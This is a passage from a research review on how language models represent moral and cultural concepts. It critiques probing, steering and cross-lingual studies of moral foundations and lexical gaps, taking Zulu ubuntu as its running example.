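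They also compared the foundations with one another by measuring how many standard deviations separated two sets of posts. Loyalty and authority were 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart in all 14 models. If the scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.52 to 0.58, so the two overlap almost completely. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 models. In one Llama model, it was 0.82 standard deviations from authority, an AUC of about 0.72. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups it with care.

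Loyalty and authority were also the most similar pair at layer 7 of Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, though their cosine similarity was only 0.33. The two studies' results are less consistent for sanctity, which he most often found together with the category of care.

The overlap between loyalty and authority might come from the models or from applying the directions to Reddit posts. A direction built from one-sentence scenes may miss how people argue about loyalty in a long post. Training a new probe on the posts themselves could test this. If the new probe distinguished loyalty from authority, that would show the model represents the distinction and the original direction missed it. Yu and colleagues suggest that training rewards compliance and so leads models to represent the two foundations more similarly. Instruction training can't be the whole explanation, because the base models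 show the same overlap.

For four of the models, they used existing sparse autoencoders to break the directions down into features. For each foundation, they took the ten features closest to its direction and had GPT-5.1 describe the passages that activated them most in a set of 50,000 web documents. Five people checked the descriptions and corrected about 8%. Some of the features were convincing, such as one for graphic descriptions of suffering, which they assigned to care. Others were unconvincing, such as one for mentions of assistants and job titles containing "assistant", which they assigned to authority, and one for the quality of scientific evidence, which they assigned to fairness. They found no feature that they could confidently assign to loyalty, which they attribute to the small number of documents. If they are right, finding features for ubuntu would surely also take more than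 50,000 documents.

### Transfer between ethical frameworks

Researchers can also train a probe on one category and test it on another, instead of comparing directions. The results for every combination form a transfer matrix, with each probe's accuracy on its own category along the diagonal. Unlike cosine similarity, transfer can be good from category A to category B and poor from B to A, because accuracy also depends on the probe's cut-off and on how the new texts vary.

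A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on its cut-off. When Reblitz-Richardson applied his probes to short stories about dilemmas, their directions still ranked the moral story above its neutral counterpart more than 90% of the time. But with the cut-offs learned from plain statements, the authority and loyalty probes did little better than chance. Only the cut-offs were wrong, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the directions had failed to transfer.

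In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) measured how accurately probes trained on one ethical framework classify questions from the same framework and from others. They tested six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate sets of questions for deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes tested on their own framework were up to 84% accurate for utilitarianism and 95% for virtue. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, a deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue questions, while a commonsense probe was 51% accurate on justice questions, which is about chance.

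Xu and colleagues argue that if the model had only a single axis from good to bad, the probes would transfer equally well across all the frameworks. But each framework came with a different question: whether a scenario should occur (deontology), whether it was just (justice), which of two scenarios was preferable (utilitarianism), or whether a behaviour reflected a given trait (virtue). The right answer to the virtue question can be yes when the trait is cruelty, so a probe for good and bad would do poorly on virtue even in a model with only a good–bad axis.

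After submitting the paper, the researchers reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning, and the probes' predictions for the two versions were only weakly correlated. They conclude that the probes rely partly on wording specific to the benchmark, but still count the uneven transfer as a robust finding. It is robust as a description but doubtful as evidence about ethics, because five datasets with different wording and questions would also produce uneven transfer.

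The probes' confidence stayed high even where transfer failed, so a high probability from an ubuntu probe on an unfamiliar kind of story would not be good evidence that the probe is right.

They also looked for scenarios on which two probes disagree. If the deontology probe gives a probability *p* and the utilitarian probe gives *q*, the conflict score is:

C = |p − q| × min(2|p − 0.5|, 2|q − 0.5|)

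The score is high only when the probes disagree and both are confident. With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.10, for example, it is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Three models answered scenarios with higher scores less consistently over ten attempts, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36. Hard scenarios might cause both the disagreement and the inconsistency, as the paper notes. The score could still help choose test cases for ubuntu. If probes for ubuntu and compassion detect different things, they should disagree about Metz's two strangers with the buttons.

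### Two steering results that seem to conflict

Yu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both steered models with their directions, and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

Yu and colleagues had the models answer a questionnaire on moral foundations, with ratings from 1 to 5. They added a foundation's direction to the activation at the last token of the prompt, with a strength of up to 20% of an activation's typical length, and calculated the average rating from the probabilities of the five answers. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score changed almost in proportion to the strength. Based on the slopes they report, a strength of 20% raised the score by about 0.28 points in one Llama model and 0.52 in a Mistral model. In the 11 models they checked, accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

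The figure of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it seems. A small push in almost any direction changes a model's output roughly in proportion, just as a short stretch of a smooth curve looks straight. The researchers also tried every layer and, among those where the score rose in a nearly straight line, kept the one with the steepest slope. With dozens of layers to choose from, an arbitrary direction would often pass too. A fair comparison would put random directions through the same search and compare effect sizes. The scores also cover only the matching foundation, so a direction that simply made the model choose higher numbers would count as a success.

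In another, more convincing test, they steered models from authority towards care and measured a different set of values. They took ratings relative to each model's own average, which removes any general tendency to give high ratings. The predicted effect was a rise in universalism and benevolence and a fall in tradition and conformity. Including two broader scores, 64 of 84 results went in the predicted direction, though these results are not all independent because the broader scores overlap with the narrower ones. Answers to a question about political views moved in the predicted direction in only 4 of 14 models.

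Xu and colleagues found that steering along their probe directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but did not improve its ethical accuracy. They take this as a sign that the directions capture the structure of the task rather than its ethical content.

Their prompt design makes this very plausible. Every prompt ended by asking for answer A or B, and the probes read the last token, just before the model produces a letter. For the utilitarian questions, the label was whether the pleasant scenario was A or B. A probe can do well there by detecting which letter the model is about to produce, and adding such a direction would shift which letter the model favors. Yu and colleagues built their directions from plain sentences with no answer options, so their directions could not have picked up a letter in this way.

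The two groups also measured different outcomes. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, both when the answer is A and when it is B. Steering towards A raises this to 90% when A is correct and lowers it to 70% when B is correct. If A and B are correct equally often, overall accuracy is still 80%. The same would happen with a genuine direction for moral acceptability, because adding it to every prompt would make the model more lenient about both good and bad acts. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of steering, but a uniform shift can show up in an average rating.

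The two results are compatible. The positive result shows that directions built from moral scenes can shift questionnaire ratings, but not that the model uses those directions to judge cases. The negative result casts doubt on one set of probe directions, but not on moral directions in general. A useful next experiment would be to steer with the directions from Yu and colleagues on forced choices between two moral considerations, presenting the options in both orders so that any preference for one answer letter cancels out.

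Reblitz-Richardson also tried steering, and calls his checks preliminary. Removing a foundation's direction affected the model's text about that foundation more than its text about the others. Adding the direction also had a selective effect, which grew with the strength of the steering. He did not compare these effects with those of random directions, and the largest effects came from steering the model far outside its normal range.

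### How much of a concept lies in two others

If ubuntu combines something like compassion with something like loyalty, comparing it with each separately isn't enough. We would also like to know how much of its direction the two can account for together. Reblitz-Richardson used a measure that does this. The combinations of two directions form a plane, called their span. Any direction of length 1 splits into a part inside this plane and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to 1. If the concept's cosines with the two directions are *a* and *b*, and the two directions have a cosine of *c* with each other, then:

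share inside the span = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

Suppose that ubuntu has a cosine of 0.7 with compassion and 0.6 with loyalty, and that compassion and loyalty have a cosine of 0.3 with each other. Compassion alone accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the ubuntu direction. For loyalty, we use only the part of its direction that is perpendicular to compassion, because adding the full 0.6² = 36% would count what the two share twice. The cosine of that part with ubuntu is (0.6 − 0.3 × 0.7) / √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.41, which adds another 17%. In total, about 66% of the ubuntu direction lies inside the span of compassion and loyalty, and 34% lies outside it.

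Reblitz-Richardson applied the measure to 300 moral dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. He trained a probe for each pair and calculated how much of the probe's direction lay in the span of the two foundations.

The average share was 11.8% at each pair's best layer, compared with 4.4% for the spans of foundations that the dilemma did not involve. Averaged over all layers, which avoids picking the best one, the figures were 9.1% and 3.9%. All moral directions have a component in common, so the comparison with uninvolved foundations is important. A random direction, with a share of about 0.1%, would be too low a baseline. For ubuntu, we should likewise compare the 66% with the share inside the span of, for example, fairness and sanctity.

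He suggests that the remaining 88% represents the conflict itself, such as the tension between two moral claims. Some of it may, but much of it could reflect writing style. His dilemmas were short narratives and his foundation texts were plain statements, and the two sets of directions formed separate clusters. This separation disappeared when he kept only the part of each direction inside the span of all six foundations, so he attributed the separation to style.

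Noise also adds to the remainder. Suppose the true ubuntu direction lies entirely inside the span, but the direction measured from a few training texts has a cosine of only 0.81 with the true one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random error is almost perpendicular to any given plane, so the share inside the span would be about 0.81² = 66%, and noise alone would produce the 34% remainder.

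We can't observe the true direction, but we can estimate it twice, using separate sets of texts. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.81 with the true direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other should be about 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66. A remainder of 34% is therefore interesting only if the cosine between independent estimates is well above 0.66. In practice it should need to be even higher, because errors in the compassion and loyalty directions also tilt the plane.

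Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured this kind of agreement for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts. They built each direction from stories about a concept and stories about its opposite. Applying the reasoning above to their figures gives a rough idea of how much of the remainder noise could explain:

| Stories on each side | Cosine between independent directions | Share noise alone would put outside |
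|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 53–61% |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 7–9% |
| 500 | 0.994–0.995 | under 1% |

Even with 8 stories on each side, the directions classified new stories well, with a median AUC between 0.81 and 0.93. A direction that classifies well may therefore still be too inaccurate for this measure. Instability is a problem for steering too. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering worked better on datasets whose directions became stable with fewer examples.

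Probing may need more texts in languages with less training data. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, split pairs of pleased and annoyed messages into halves and compared the sentiment directions from each half. Across four models, the cosine between the two directions was 0.74 to 0.87 in English but 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba, although probes still predicted sentiment in Yoruba better than chance. In every comparison they could make, differences in means agreed better across halves than the weights of logistic probes did, which is a reason to prefer differences in means for measuring the span.

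More data reduces noise but does not remove a surface cue that runs through all the texts. If only the ubuntu stories are set in villages, both halves of them will produce the same village component outside the span. Said and colleagues found an extreme case. At one layer, the two halves of their Yoruba data agreed at 0.94, but the direction was almost identical to one that distinguished long messages from short ones.

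The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared steering directions made from the same examples with different prompts. The directions changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts, but the cosine similarity between pairs of them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

Reblitz-Richardson's results show that a foundation's direction can depend heavily on the dataset. For each foundation, he compared a direction from his own texts with one from five of the psychologists' published scenes. The highest cosine was 0.21, for liberty, and the cosine for authority was only 0.07. Within his own texts, directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method. His direction for care, for example, was therefore typically more similar to his directions for other foundations than to the direction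 for care from the published scenes. This doesn't prove that the directions are arbitrary, because five scenes give a very noisy direction and using the same neutral texts for all the foundations raised the average of 0.41. His resampling check found most of his directions stable, but it reused the same texts, so it could not have detected dependence on the dataset.

To test whether the 34% is specific to ubuntu, a researcher could have two groups of people write separate sets of stories in different settings, compute an ubuntu direction from each set, and remove the compassion and loyalty components from both. If the remainders point the same way, noise and setting are unlikely explanations. The remainder should also distinguish ubuntu stories from stories like the one about the club member who sends money to strangers abroad. If it doesn't, it probably reflects something else the ubuntu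 stories have in common.

### Common categories from Western theories

The categories in these studies come from Western psychology and philosophy, and the texts were in English. Care, fairness and duty are also common topics, and researchers can draw on thousands of labelled examples. A model that separates these categories may not separate a concept that is rare in its training data.

Yu and colleagues cite research showing that the relations between the moral foundations vary considerably between societies, and that the division into individualising and binding foundations may partly reflect Western samples. A model that does not reproduce this division therefore does not necessarily represent morality incorrectly.

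Xu and colleagues found that commonsense probes transferred unusually badly in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they suggest that Chinese philosophical traditions might be the reason. But the Qwen models in the same study are also Chinese and didn't show this pattern. The DeepSeek model was also trained differently, on the outputs of a reasoning model, so culture is only one of several possible explanations.

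The problems with method apply more directly to minority concepts than the findings do. A probe's failure to separate ubuntu from loyalty would not show that the model lacks the concept of ubuntu, since Yu and colleagues' directions barely separated loyalty from authority, with about 200 scenes for each. A study of ubuntu should therefore include a pair of familiar concepts, such as compassion and loyalty, with the same number of texts from the same writers. If the probe can't separate those two either, its failure on ubuntu isn't evidence about ubuntu in particular.

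## Whether a concept from another language keeps its own representation

A model that reads both Zulu and English might map *ubuntu* onto the nearest concept it has learned from English, such as compassion, so that the Zulu word is just another name for that concept. Or it might represent ubuntu separately, with its own position relative to compassion, loyalty and reciprocity. It could also keep the concepts apart in its middle layers but still choose the nearest English word when it answers in English.

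A lexical gap occurs when one language has a word for a concept and another doesn't. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, count a word as a gap if the other language has no single word for it, even if a phrase would do. They include German *Schadenfreude*, joy at another's misfortune. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) separates words for things that other cultures don't have from words whose apparent translation misses a nuance. Ubuntu is closer to the second kind, which probably makes it easier for a model to absorb, because English has several concepts that nearly fit.

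Translation errors sometimes look like absorption. In *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity*, Khalilia, Otterbacher and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 to translate between Indonesian and Banjarese, a language of Borneo. It translated *kembili*, a particular root vegetable, as a general word for tuberous vegetables, and *palajau*, a local fruit, as the name of a different plant. Like other wrong answers, these errors don't show whether the model never learned the words or just found no suitable word in the other language.

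### The shared-space hypothesis

Many researchers think that a multilingual model processes text in three stages, a view called the shared-space hypothesis. The early layers convert the input into a representation that is largely the same for every language, the middle layers work on that representation, and the last layers convert the result into the output language.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) ran an early and influential test in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into word probabilities using the model's own final step. In Llama-2, which was trained mostly on English, the lens often produced English words at intermediate layers even when neither the input nor the output was English. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) then proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models share representations of meaning across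 languages and other kinds of input, such as images.

In a space shared across languages, ubuntu could have its own representation, which both Zulu and English texts activate, or it could be absorbed into other concepts. Absorption is more likely if the shared space is organised around English.

Evidence that the language of a model's intermediate layers is English depends heavily on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations. The plain logit lens gave English a lot of probability. A tuned version, which first corrects for differences between an intermediate layer and the last one, favoured the languages in the task. A third method, which compares an activation with the regions where each language's activations usually lie instead of using words, also favoured the task languages. The English signal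 was weaker in models with more multilingual training. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and left out languages with very little training data, so their results provide little evidence about Zulu.

The logit lens also has trouble with lexical gaps because it can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary. For common concepts, it sometimes returns words from several languages at once. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that the concept of music appeared in a model's middle layers as words in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian, although the recordings and prompts were in English. If a concept has no token of its own, the lens can only return other tokens. If it returned "kindness" for an ubuntu story, the model might have reduced ubuntu to kindness, or "kindness" might be the closest token available.

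Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this problem by changing a model's activations and observing the translation. Suppose the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers average activations from prompts that translate "mill" between other languages, then replace the activation for "skirt" with that average. If the model then writes *moulin*, French for "mill", the average must contain the concept in a form that French output can use. In EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this usually worked about as well as ordinary translation or better, from early in training.

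This is good evidence of a shared space for ordinary nouns, but the method excludes lexical gaps because Körner and colleagues drew their words from a list that people had translated into 13 languages. Averaging over languages also removes what is specific to one of them. French *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and replacing its activation with the average shifted the translation from the fruit to "attorney", the sense that other languages' words shared. An average over Zulu *ubuntu* and its usual translations might likewise keep only the sense of kindness.

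Their results are relevant to minority concepts because the replacement failed more often for rare words, and some rare words almost never came out right. Frequency mattered much less in ordinary translation. When the model produced a related but wrong word, it more often chose a broader term, such as "drink" for "liquor", than a narrower one. ChatGPT-4 made the same kind of error with *kembili*.

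### Sharing does not make the space neutral

Languages that share a model's representation space can also change one another's concepts. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with the same architecture and tokenizer. Some learned only English, while others also learned one of eight languages, including Chinese, Persian and Indonesian. The researchers used 3,000 common English words to rotate each pair of models into the same coordinates, and checked where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as individual versus collective. A model that had also learned Chinese might place "wedding dress" closer to red and further from white than an English-only model would.

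The English concepts differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between English-only models trained from different random starting points. On average, the difference was largest in the middle layers. A bilingual model must either see less English or train for longer than its English-only partner. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore made one comparison with equal amounts of English and another with equal training length, and found the difference in both.

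The influence might therefore run from Zulu to English as well as from English to Zulu. But the second language made up half of these models' training, while Zulu makes up a tiny fraction of most models' training data. We can't tell from the experiment whether such a small amount would have a noticeable effect.

Words that are translations of each other can still relate differently to other words in their languages. In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) ranked all pairs of 196 basic concepts by similarity within each of 81 languages, then compared the rankings between languages. The average rank correlation was only about 0.09 in one model and 0.07 in another, where 1 means identical rankings. Both were still higher than the correlations for randomly shuffled concept labels.

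I would not conclude that languages organise basic concepts almost independently. The researchers used older models and gave them single words without context. Poor representations of words in less common languages would also lower the correlations. Relations among what Wang and colleagues call sociocultural concepts were somewhat more alike across languages than relations among concepts of nature and motion. But their sociocultural group consists of things like colours, numerals and tools, so the result is not direct evidence about moral concepts.

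Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that some concepts have no faithful counterpart in another language. They represent a concept as a cloud of activations, one for each sentence in which people use the word. A good mapping between languages should match the centres of the two concepts' clouds and preserve which uses are close to one another, but they argue that for some concepts no mapping can do both. For example, a mapping might place the centre of the cloud for *ubuntu* near "compassion" but lose the difference between using the word to praise a person and using it to appeal to a philosophy.

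Their definition is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. They cite a test of translation in 204 languages, with ten sentences for each, in which language family and the amount of available data both predicted quality. The writing system was not a statistically significant predictor. These results fit their view that structure matters, but they fit equally well with the simpler view that models have learned some languages badly. Related languages also often have similar amounts of data, which makes the effects of family and data hard to separate.

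### Korean and English emotion words

Jung and colleagues tested lexical gaps directly, using a hand-checked list of Korean and English emotion adjectives that marks words with no single-word equivalent in the other language. From it they took 19 Korean and 27 English gap words and, for comparison, 209 Korean and 235 English words with a translation.

The researchers put each adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean equivalent, and ran it through models trained on Korean and English. If the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they averaged their activations. They kept the ten combinations of model and layer that best distinguished true translations from mismatched pairs.

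For each word, they then found the most similar word in the other language. Cosine similarity alone can mislead here, because some words are close to almost everything. They used a corrected score:

score(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here *r(x)* is the average cosine between the word *x* and its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, and *r(y)* is the same for *y*. If a Korean word has a cosine of 0.60 with its nearest English neighbour, and the two averages are 0.40 and 0.45, its score is 1.20 − 0.85 = 0.35. A gap word might have a cosine of 0.58 with its nearest neighbour and averages of 0.52 and 0.50, which gives a score of 1.16 − 1.02 = 0.14. Its score is lower because its ten nearest English neighbours are, on average, almost as close to it as the nearest one.

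The researchers repeated this in 4,000 versions of the space. They varied the model and layer, the random split of the words, and whether they compressed the activations or rotated one language to fit the other. Gap words tended to score lower than other words in 94% of the versions with Korean as the starting language and 97% of those with English. These percentages are weaker evidence than they sound, because a version counted if its AUC was even slightly above 0.5, and all 4,000 versions reused the same few gap words.

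The classifiers are more informative. Jung and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the scores from the unrotated versions, leaving out one word at a time and predicting whether it was a gap. The AUC was 0.81 for Korean words (95% confidence interval about 0.69 to 0.93, by a standard approximation) and 0.76 for English ones (about 0.65 to 0.87). The classifiers caught 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but they also produced a good number of false alarms. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the classifier's settings after comparing results. With some other settings, it caught only 11 of the Korean gap words.

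Most of the gap words were farther from their nearest word in the other language than ordinary translations are from each other. The results are therefore evidence against complete absorption, at least for emotion words in models trained heavily on both languages. The words may still have been partly absorbed, and the finding may not hold for Zulu, which is much less well represented in most models than Korean was in these.

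### A distinct concept or a badly learned word

We would expect weak alignment if a model had a distinct concept for a gap word, but also if it had seen the word too rarely to learn what it means. Jung and colleagues report no control for word frequency, which could affect their results.

Suppose the score depends only on frequency, so every common word scores 0.30 and every rare word scores 0.20, whether or not it has a translation. Suppose also that 80% of gap words are rare, compared with 20% of other words. If we pick one gap word and one other word at random, the gap word scores lower 64% of the time and the two tie 32% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.80, almost the same as the real figure for Korean. I made up the share of rare words, so this example shows only that frequency could explain the result.

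The most direct control is to match each gap word with translatable words of about the same frequency in a large corpus. A regression can do something similar while using all the words:

score = a + b × gap + c × log(frequency) + d × (number of tokens)

Here *gap* is 1 for gap words and 0 for others. If *b* stays clearly negative, frequency and the number of tokens can't account for the whole difference. But with only 19 gap words, the estimate of *b* would be imprecise.

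Frequency is also an imperfect measure of how well a model has learned a word, so it helps to test that separately. We could ask native speakers which words in their own language are closest in meaning, and check whether the model's activations agree. For a known gap word, the two measurements together separate the main cases:

| Relations within its own language | Close match in English | No close match in English |
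|---|---|---|
| Agree with native speakers | At least partly absorbed | Distinct concept |
| Disagree with native speakers | Unfamiliar name for an English concept | Badly learned word |

The distance between "ubuntu" and English words in the model's representations would mean little unless the model also placed "ubuntu" correctly relative to the Zulu words for pity, kindness and loyalty.

Tokenisation can hide a lexical gap or create a false one. The classifier missed one English gap word, "lovesick", and Jung and colleagues suspect this was because it is a compound. The average of pieces such as "love" and "sick" may have ended up near Korean words for those ideas. A tokenizer that splits *ubuntu* into meaningless fragments could instead make the word seem unlike anything in English. Including the number of tokens in the regression helps, but doesn't show whether the pieces are meaningful.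 Comparing whole name-free stories is safer because no single word carries the concept.

Ubuntu poses another problem because English has borrowed the word. A search for the nearest English neighbour of Zulu *ubuntu* would probably return English "ubuntu", so researchers would have to exclude it from the candidates. Because the two words are spelled the same, a model may also treat them alike even if it has learned almost nothing about the Zulu use.

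### Nine African languages in Gemma 4 31B

*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (Said and Shock, 2026) is one of the few studies to include African languages, among them Zulu. Said and Shock examined Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, in nine African languages and, for comparison, Danish, Finnish and Quechua. Their content was cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half of them African and half Western. None of it concerned morality, so the study shows how this model shares information across languages but not how it would represent ubuntu.

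They built 1,628 English sentences by putting 44 names into 37 templates, and had Gemini 3 Pro translate them. They then trained a probe on the English activations to tell the four types of thing apart and applied it unchanged to the other languages, using names that were not in its training data. They also computed a direction in each language from Western to African content by difference in means, and measured its angle to the English one. These are some of the results at layer 19 of 60:

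| Language | Accuracy of English probe | Angle to English direction | SVCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 71% | 26° | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 61% | 75° | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 54% | 54° | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Quechua | 51% | 51° | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Zulu | 40% | 84° | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Yoruba | 26% | 76° | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Chance accuracy was 25%, so the probe transferred well to Danish and not at all to Yoruba. Swahili had the second-best transfer, but its direction was 75° from the English one, a cosine of 0.26. For Zulu, the cosine was about 0.10. Transfer and angle can differ because the probe classified things by type, while the direction contrasted regions.

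The last two columns compare all the activations in the two languages, and a higher score means they are more similar. SVCCA finds the combinations of activation values in each language that correlate best, and the score here is the average of the top five correlations. By this measure, Yoruba was almost as similar to English as Danish was. The Procrustes measure, which rotates all of one language's activations together to fit the other's, clearly separated Yoruba from Danish. Gemma was also compared with another model, Aya Expanse 32B. At every depth compared, SVCCA showed African languages closer to English in Aya, while Procrustes showed them closer in Gemma.

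Whether a language "shares" its representations with English depends on how much adjustment we allow before comparing them. A low cosine similarity between an ubuntu direction from Zulu stories and one from English stories could mean that the model has two different concepts, or that it has the same concept in a rotated form. Familiar concepts are a useful check. If the directions for compassion in Zulu and English are also nearly perpendicular, the large angle is not specific to ubuntu.

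The directions from Western to African content were much more alike among the African languages than between those languages and the other three, with average cosines of 0.75 and 0.35 at layer 19. This held even between unrelated language families at 5 of the 12 layers sampled. Said and Shock call this pattern a regional semantic hub and say it applies only to this contrast. Because each language's direction appears in many of the pairs, the statistical tests are less reliable than they look. Language family also seemed to matter. The directions for Yoruba and Igbo, which are related, were more alike than either was to Hausa's on average at 11 of the 12 layers, although all three are Nigerian languages.

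Translation might explain part of this. Nobody independently checked Gemini's translations, and some of the English sentences were already odd because the same template described both Bamako and couscous as situated in a region. Bad translations would make a language look less like English, while literal ones would have the opposite effect because they carry over English structure and word choice. If Gemini translated into all the African languages in a similar way, that alone might make their directions agree.

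The danger is greater for ubuntu. If researchers translate English stories about ubuntu into Zulu, they may find that the model treats the two languages alike only because the Zulu stories contain an English speaker's idea of the concept. It would be better for Zulu speakers to write the stories in Zulu, for other people to translate them into English, and for a third group to check whether the translations keep the reason for each act.

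Tokenisation is another possible explanation. Said and Shock averaged over all the tokens in a sentence. If a tokenizer splits Yoruba into more pieces than English, the name of the city or food makes up a smaller share of the average. The English probe then receives a weaker signal and may fail even if the model represents the name the same way in both languages. Dilution alone would shorten a direction without rotating it, and the researchers removed differences in length by scaling every direction to length 1. But rarely seen pieces might change the activations in other ways. Reading the activation at the end of the name, instead of averaging over the sentence, would test for dilution. One could also compare the English probe with one trained on Yoruba. If the Yoruba probe succeeds where the English one fails, the information is there in a different form.

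### Steering towards a country

In a second experiment, Said and Shock steered the same model towards Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya or South Africa. They computed a direction for each country from 200 pairs of English sentences. In each pair, one sentence was about the country's culture and the other was about a Western counterpart. They added each direction at layer 24 while the model answered 40 prompts that named none of the four countries. For comparison, they also added five random directions at the same strengths.

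In one prompt, the model had to give the nickname of "this country's" football team. Without steering, it gave Australia's. Steering with the four directions produced the Super Eagles, the Black Stars, the Harambee Stars and Bafana Bafana, each correct for its country, while a random direction produced England's Three Lions.

Across all prompts, the answers matched the intended country 68% to 89% of the time at the best strength for each direction, compared with 4% to 8% for random directions. An answer counted if either a keyword list or a model acting as judge assigned it to the country. Requiring both lowered the rates to 44% to 62%. The researchers chose the best strengths using the same answers they reported, which inflates the figures a little, but not nearly enough to explain the gap from random directions.

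The directions weren't always specific. At a moderate strength, the one for Ghana produced Nigerian content as often as Ghanaian content, at 39% each. A direction for ubuntu might likewise produce content about compassion as often as content about ubuntu, so a test would need to compare it with directions for related concepts as well as random ones.

Researchers could also easily mistake a word's association with a country for a separate representation of the concept. Steering towards South Africa would probably make a model mention ubuntu more often, just as it made the model mention Bafana Bafana, but the model could still treat ubuntu as compassion.

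The connection between the two experiments is untested. The experiments used different texts and separately constructed directions, and all the steering was in English. Testing the connection would require steering with the directions from the first experiment, preferably with prompts in African languages as well.

### English and Chinese moral probes

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied morality across languages in *The Straight and Narrow*. They took moral words from an English dictionary and a Chinese one, each organised by five moral foundations, and had Gemini 3 Pro write sentences around them. Each foundation had a virtue and a vice, which made ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. In a Llama-3.1 model, a probe chose the right category 65.6% of the time in English, at layer 17, and about 63% in Chinese, at about the same depth.

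They then trained separate probes for each category in one language and tested them on the other. They subtracted the accuracy from Chinese to English from the accuracy from English to Chinese:

δ = accuracy(English → Chinese) − accuracy(Chinese → English)

The Chinese probes transferred better for care (δ of about −0.28) and disloyalty (−0.29). The English probes transferred better for the virtues of sanctity (0.30) and authority (0.22). Probes for the vice of sanctity, which covers degradation and impurity, transferred well in both directions. Those for unfairness, the virtue of loyalty and the vice of authority transferred poorly in both directions.

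Hu and colleagues interpret the asymmetries as differences in breadth. They suggest that the Chinese representation of care covers the English one and more, because it includes *ren*, the Confucian virtue of benevolence. That is possible, but a difference in transfer accuracy is weak evidence for it. A probe's cut-off may suit one language better than the other; a similar problem arose when Reblitz-Richardson moved his probes from statements to stories. The Chinese probes may also be more robust because the Chinese set had 11,014 sentences and the English set had 4,208.

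The two sets of sentences aren't translations of each other, either. This avoids carrying English ideas over into Chinese, but it also gives the categories different contents. The Chinese dictionary lists incorruptibility under loyalty, so one of the loyalty sentences is about an official who refuses bribes. In the English data, that sentence would belong under fairness. The Chinese data also counts holding a protest as a vice against authority. An English probe may fail on these sentences because the dictionary's compilers defined the categories differently, even if the model represents loyalty the same way in both languages.

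The sentences also contain the dictionary words, so a model that knows their translations could use this surface cue in the other language. A fairer test would use stories that don't name the concept, written by speakers of each language, with a second set of labels from speakers of the other language.

Hu and colleagues also computed a direction from vice to virtue for each foundation and used it to steer the model. At the highest strength they used, the care direction raised the share of virtuous responses from 65% to 92%, as scored by a judge model. To check what the directions meant, they fed each one back into the model and prompted it for the name of the concept. The fairness direction produced "justice", and the care direction produced "respect for living beings". But the authority direction also produced "justice", and the sanctity direction produced "doing good and avoiding harm".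 The researchers take these outputs as confirmation, but to me they suggest that some of the directions mostly represent a general difference between good and bad.

The Chinese dictionary includes words for *ren* and filial piety to cover concepts specific to Chinese culture. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences for these words with all the other sentences under care or authority, so their results don't show whether the model represents *ren* separately. With little extra work, one could use their data to test this by selecting the sentences about *ren*, training a probe to distinguish them from other Chinese sentences about care, and checking whether the probe still works when the sentences no longer contain the word.

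## Whether dominant moral and cultural categories absorb minority ones

A language model might merge a minority concept such as *ren* or ubuntu with a dominant category. If it learned what counts as right mostly from English text, its judgments about ubuntu could shift towards compassion or general good behaviour. It could also confuse ubuntu with a neighbouring culture's ideas, or it may have learned so little about ubuntu that there is almost nothing to merge. Studies of cultural norms and facts provide some evidence on each possibility, but none tested ubuntu.

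### An ethics direction from English-language judgments

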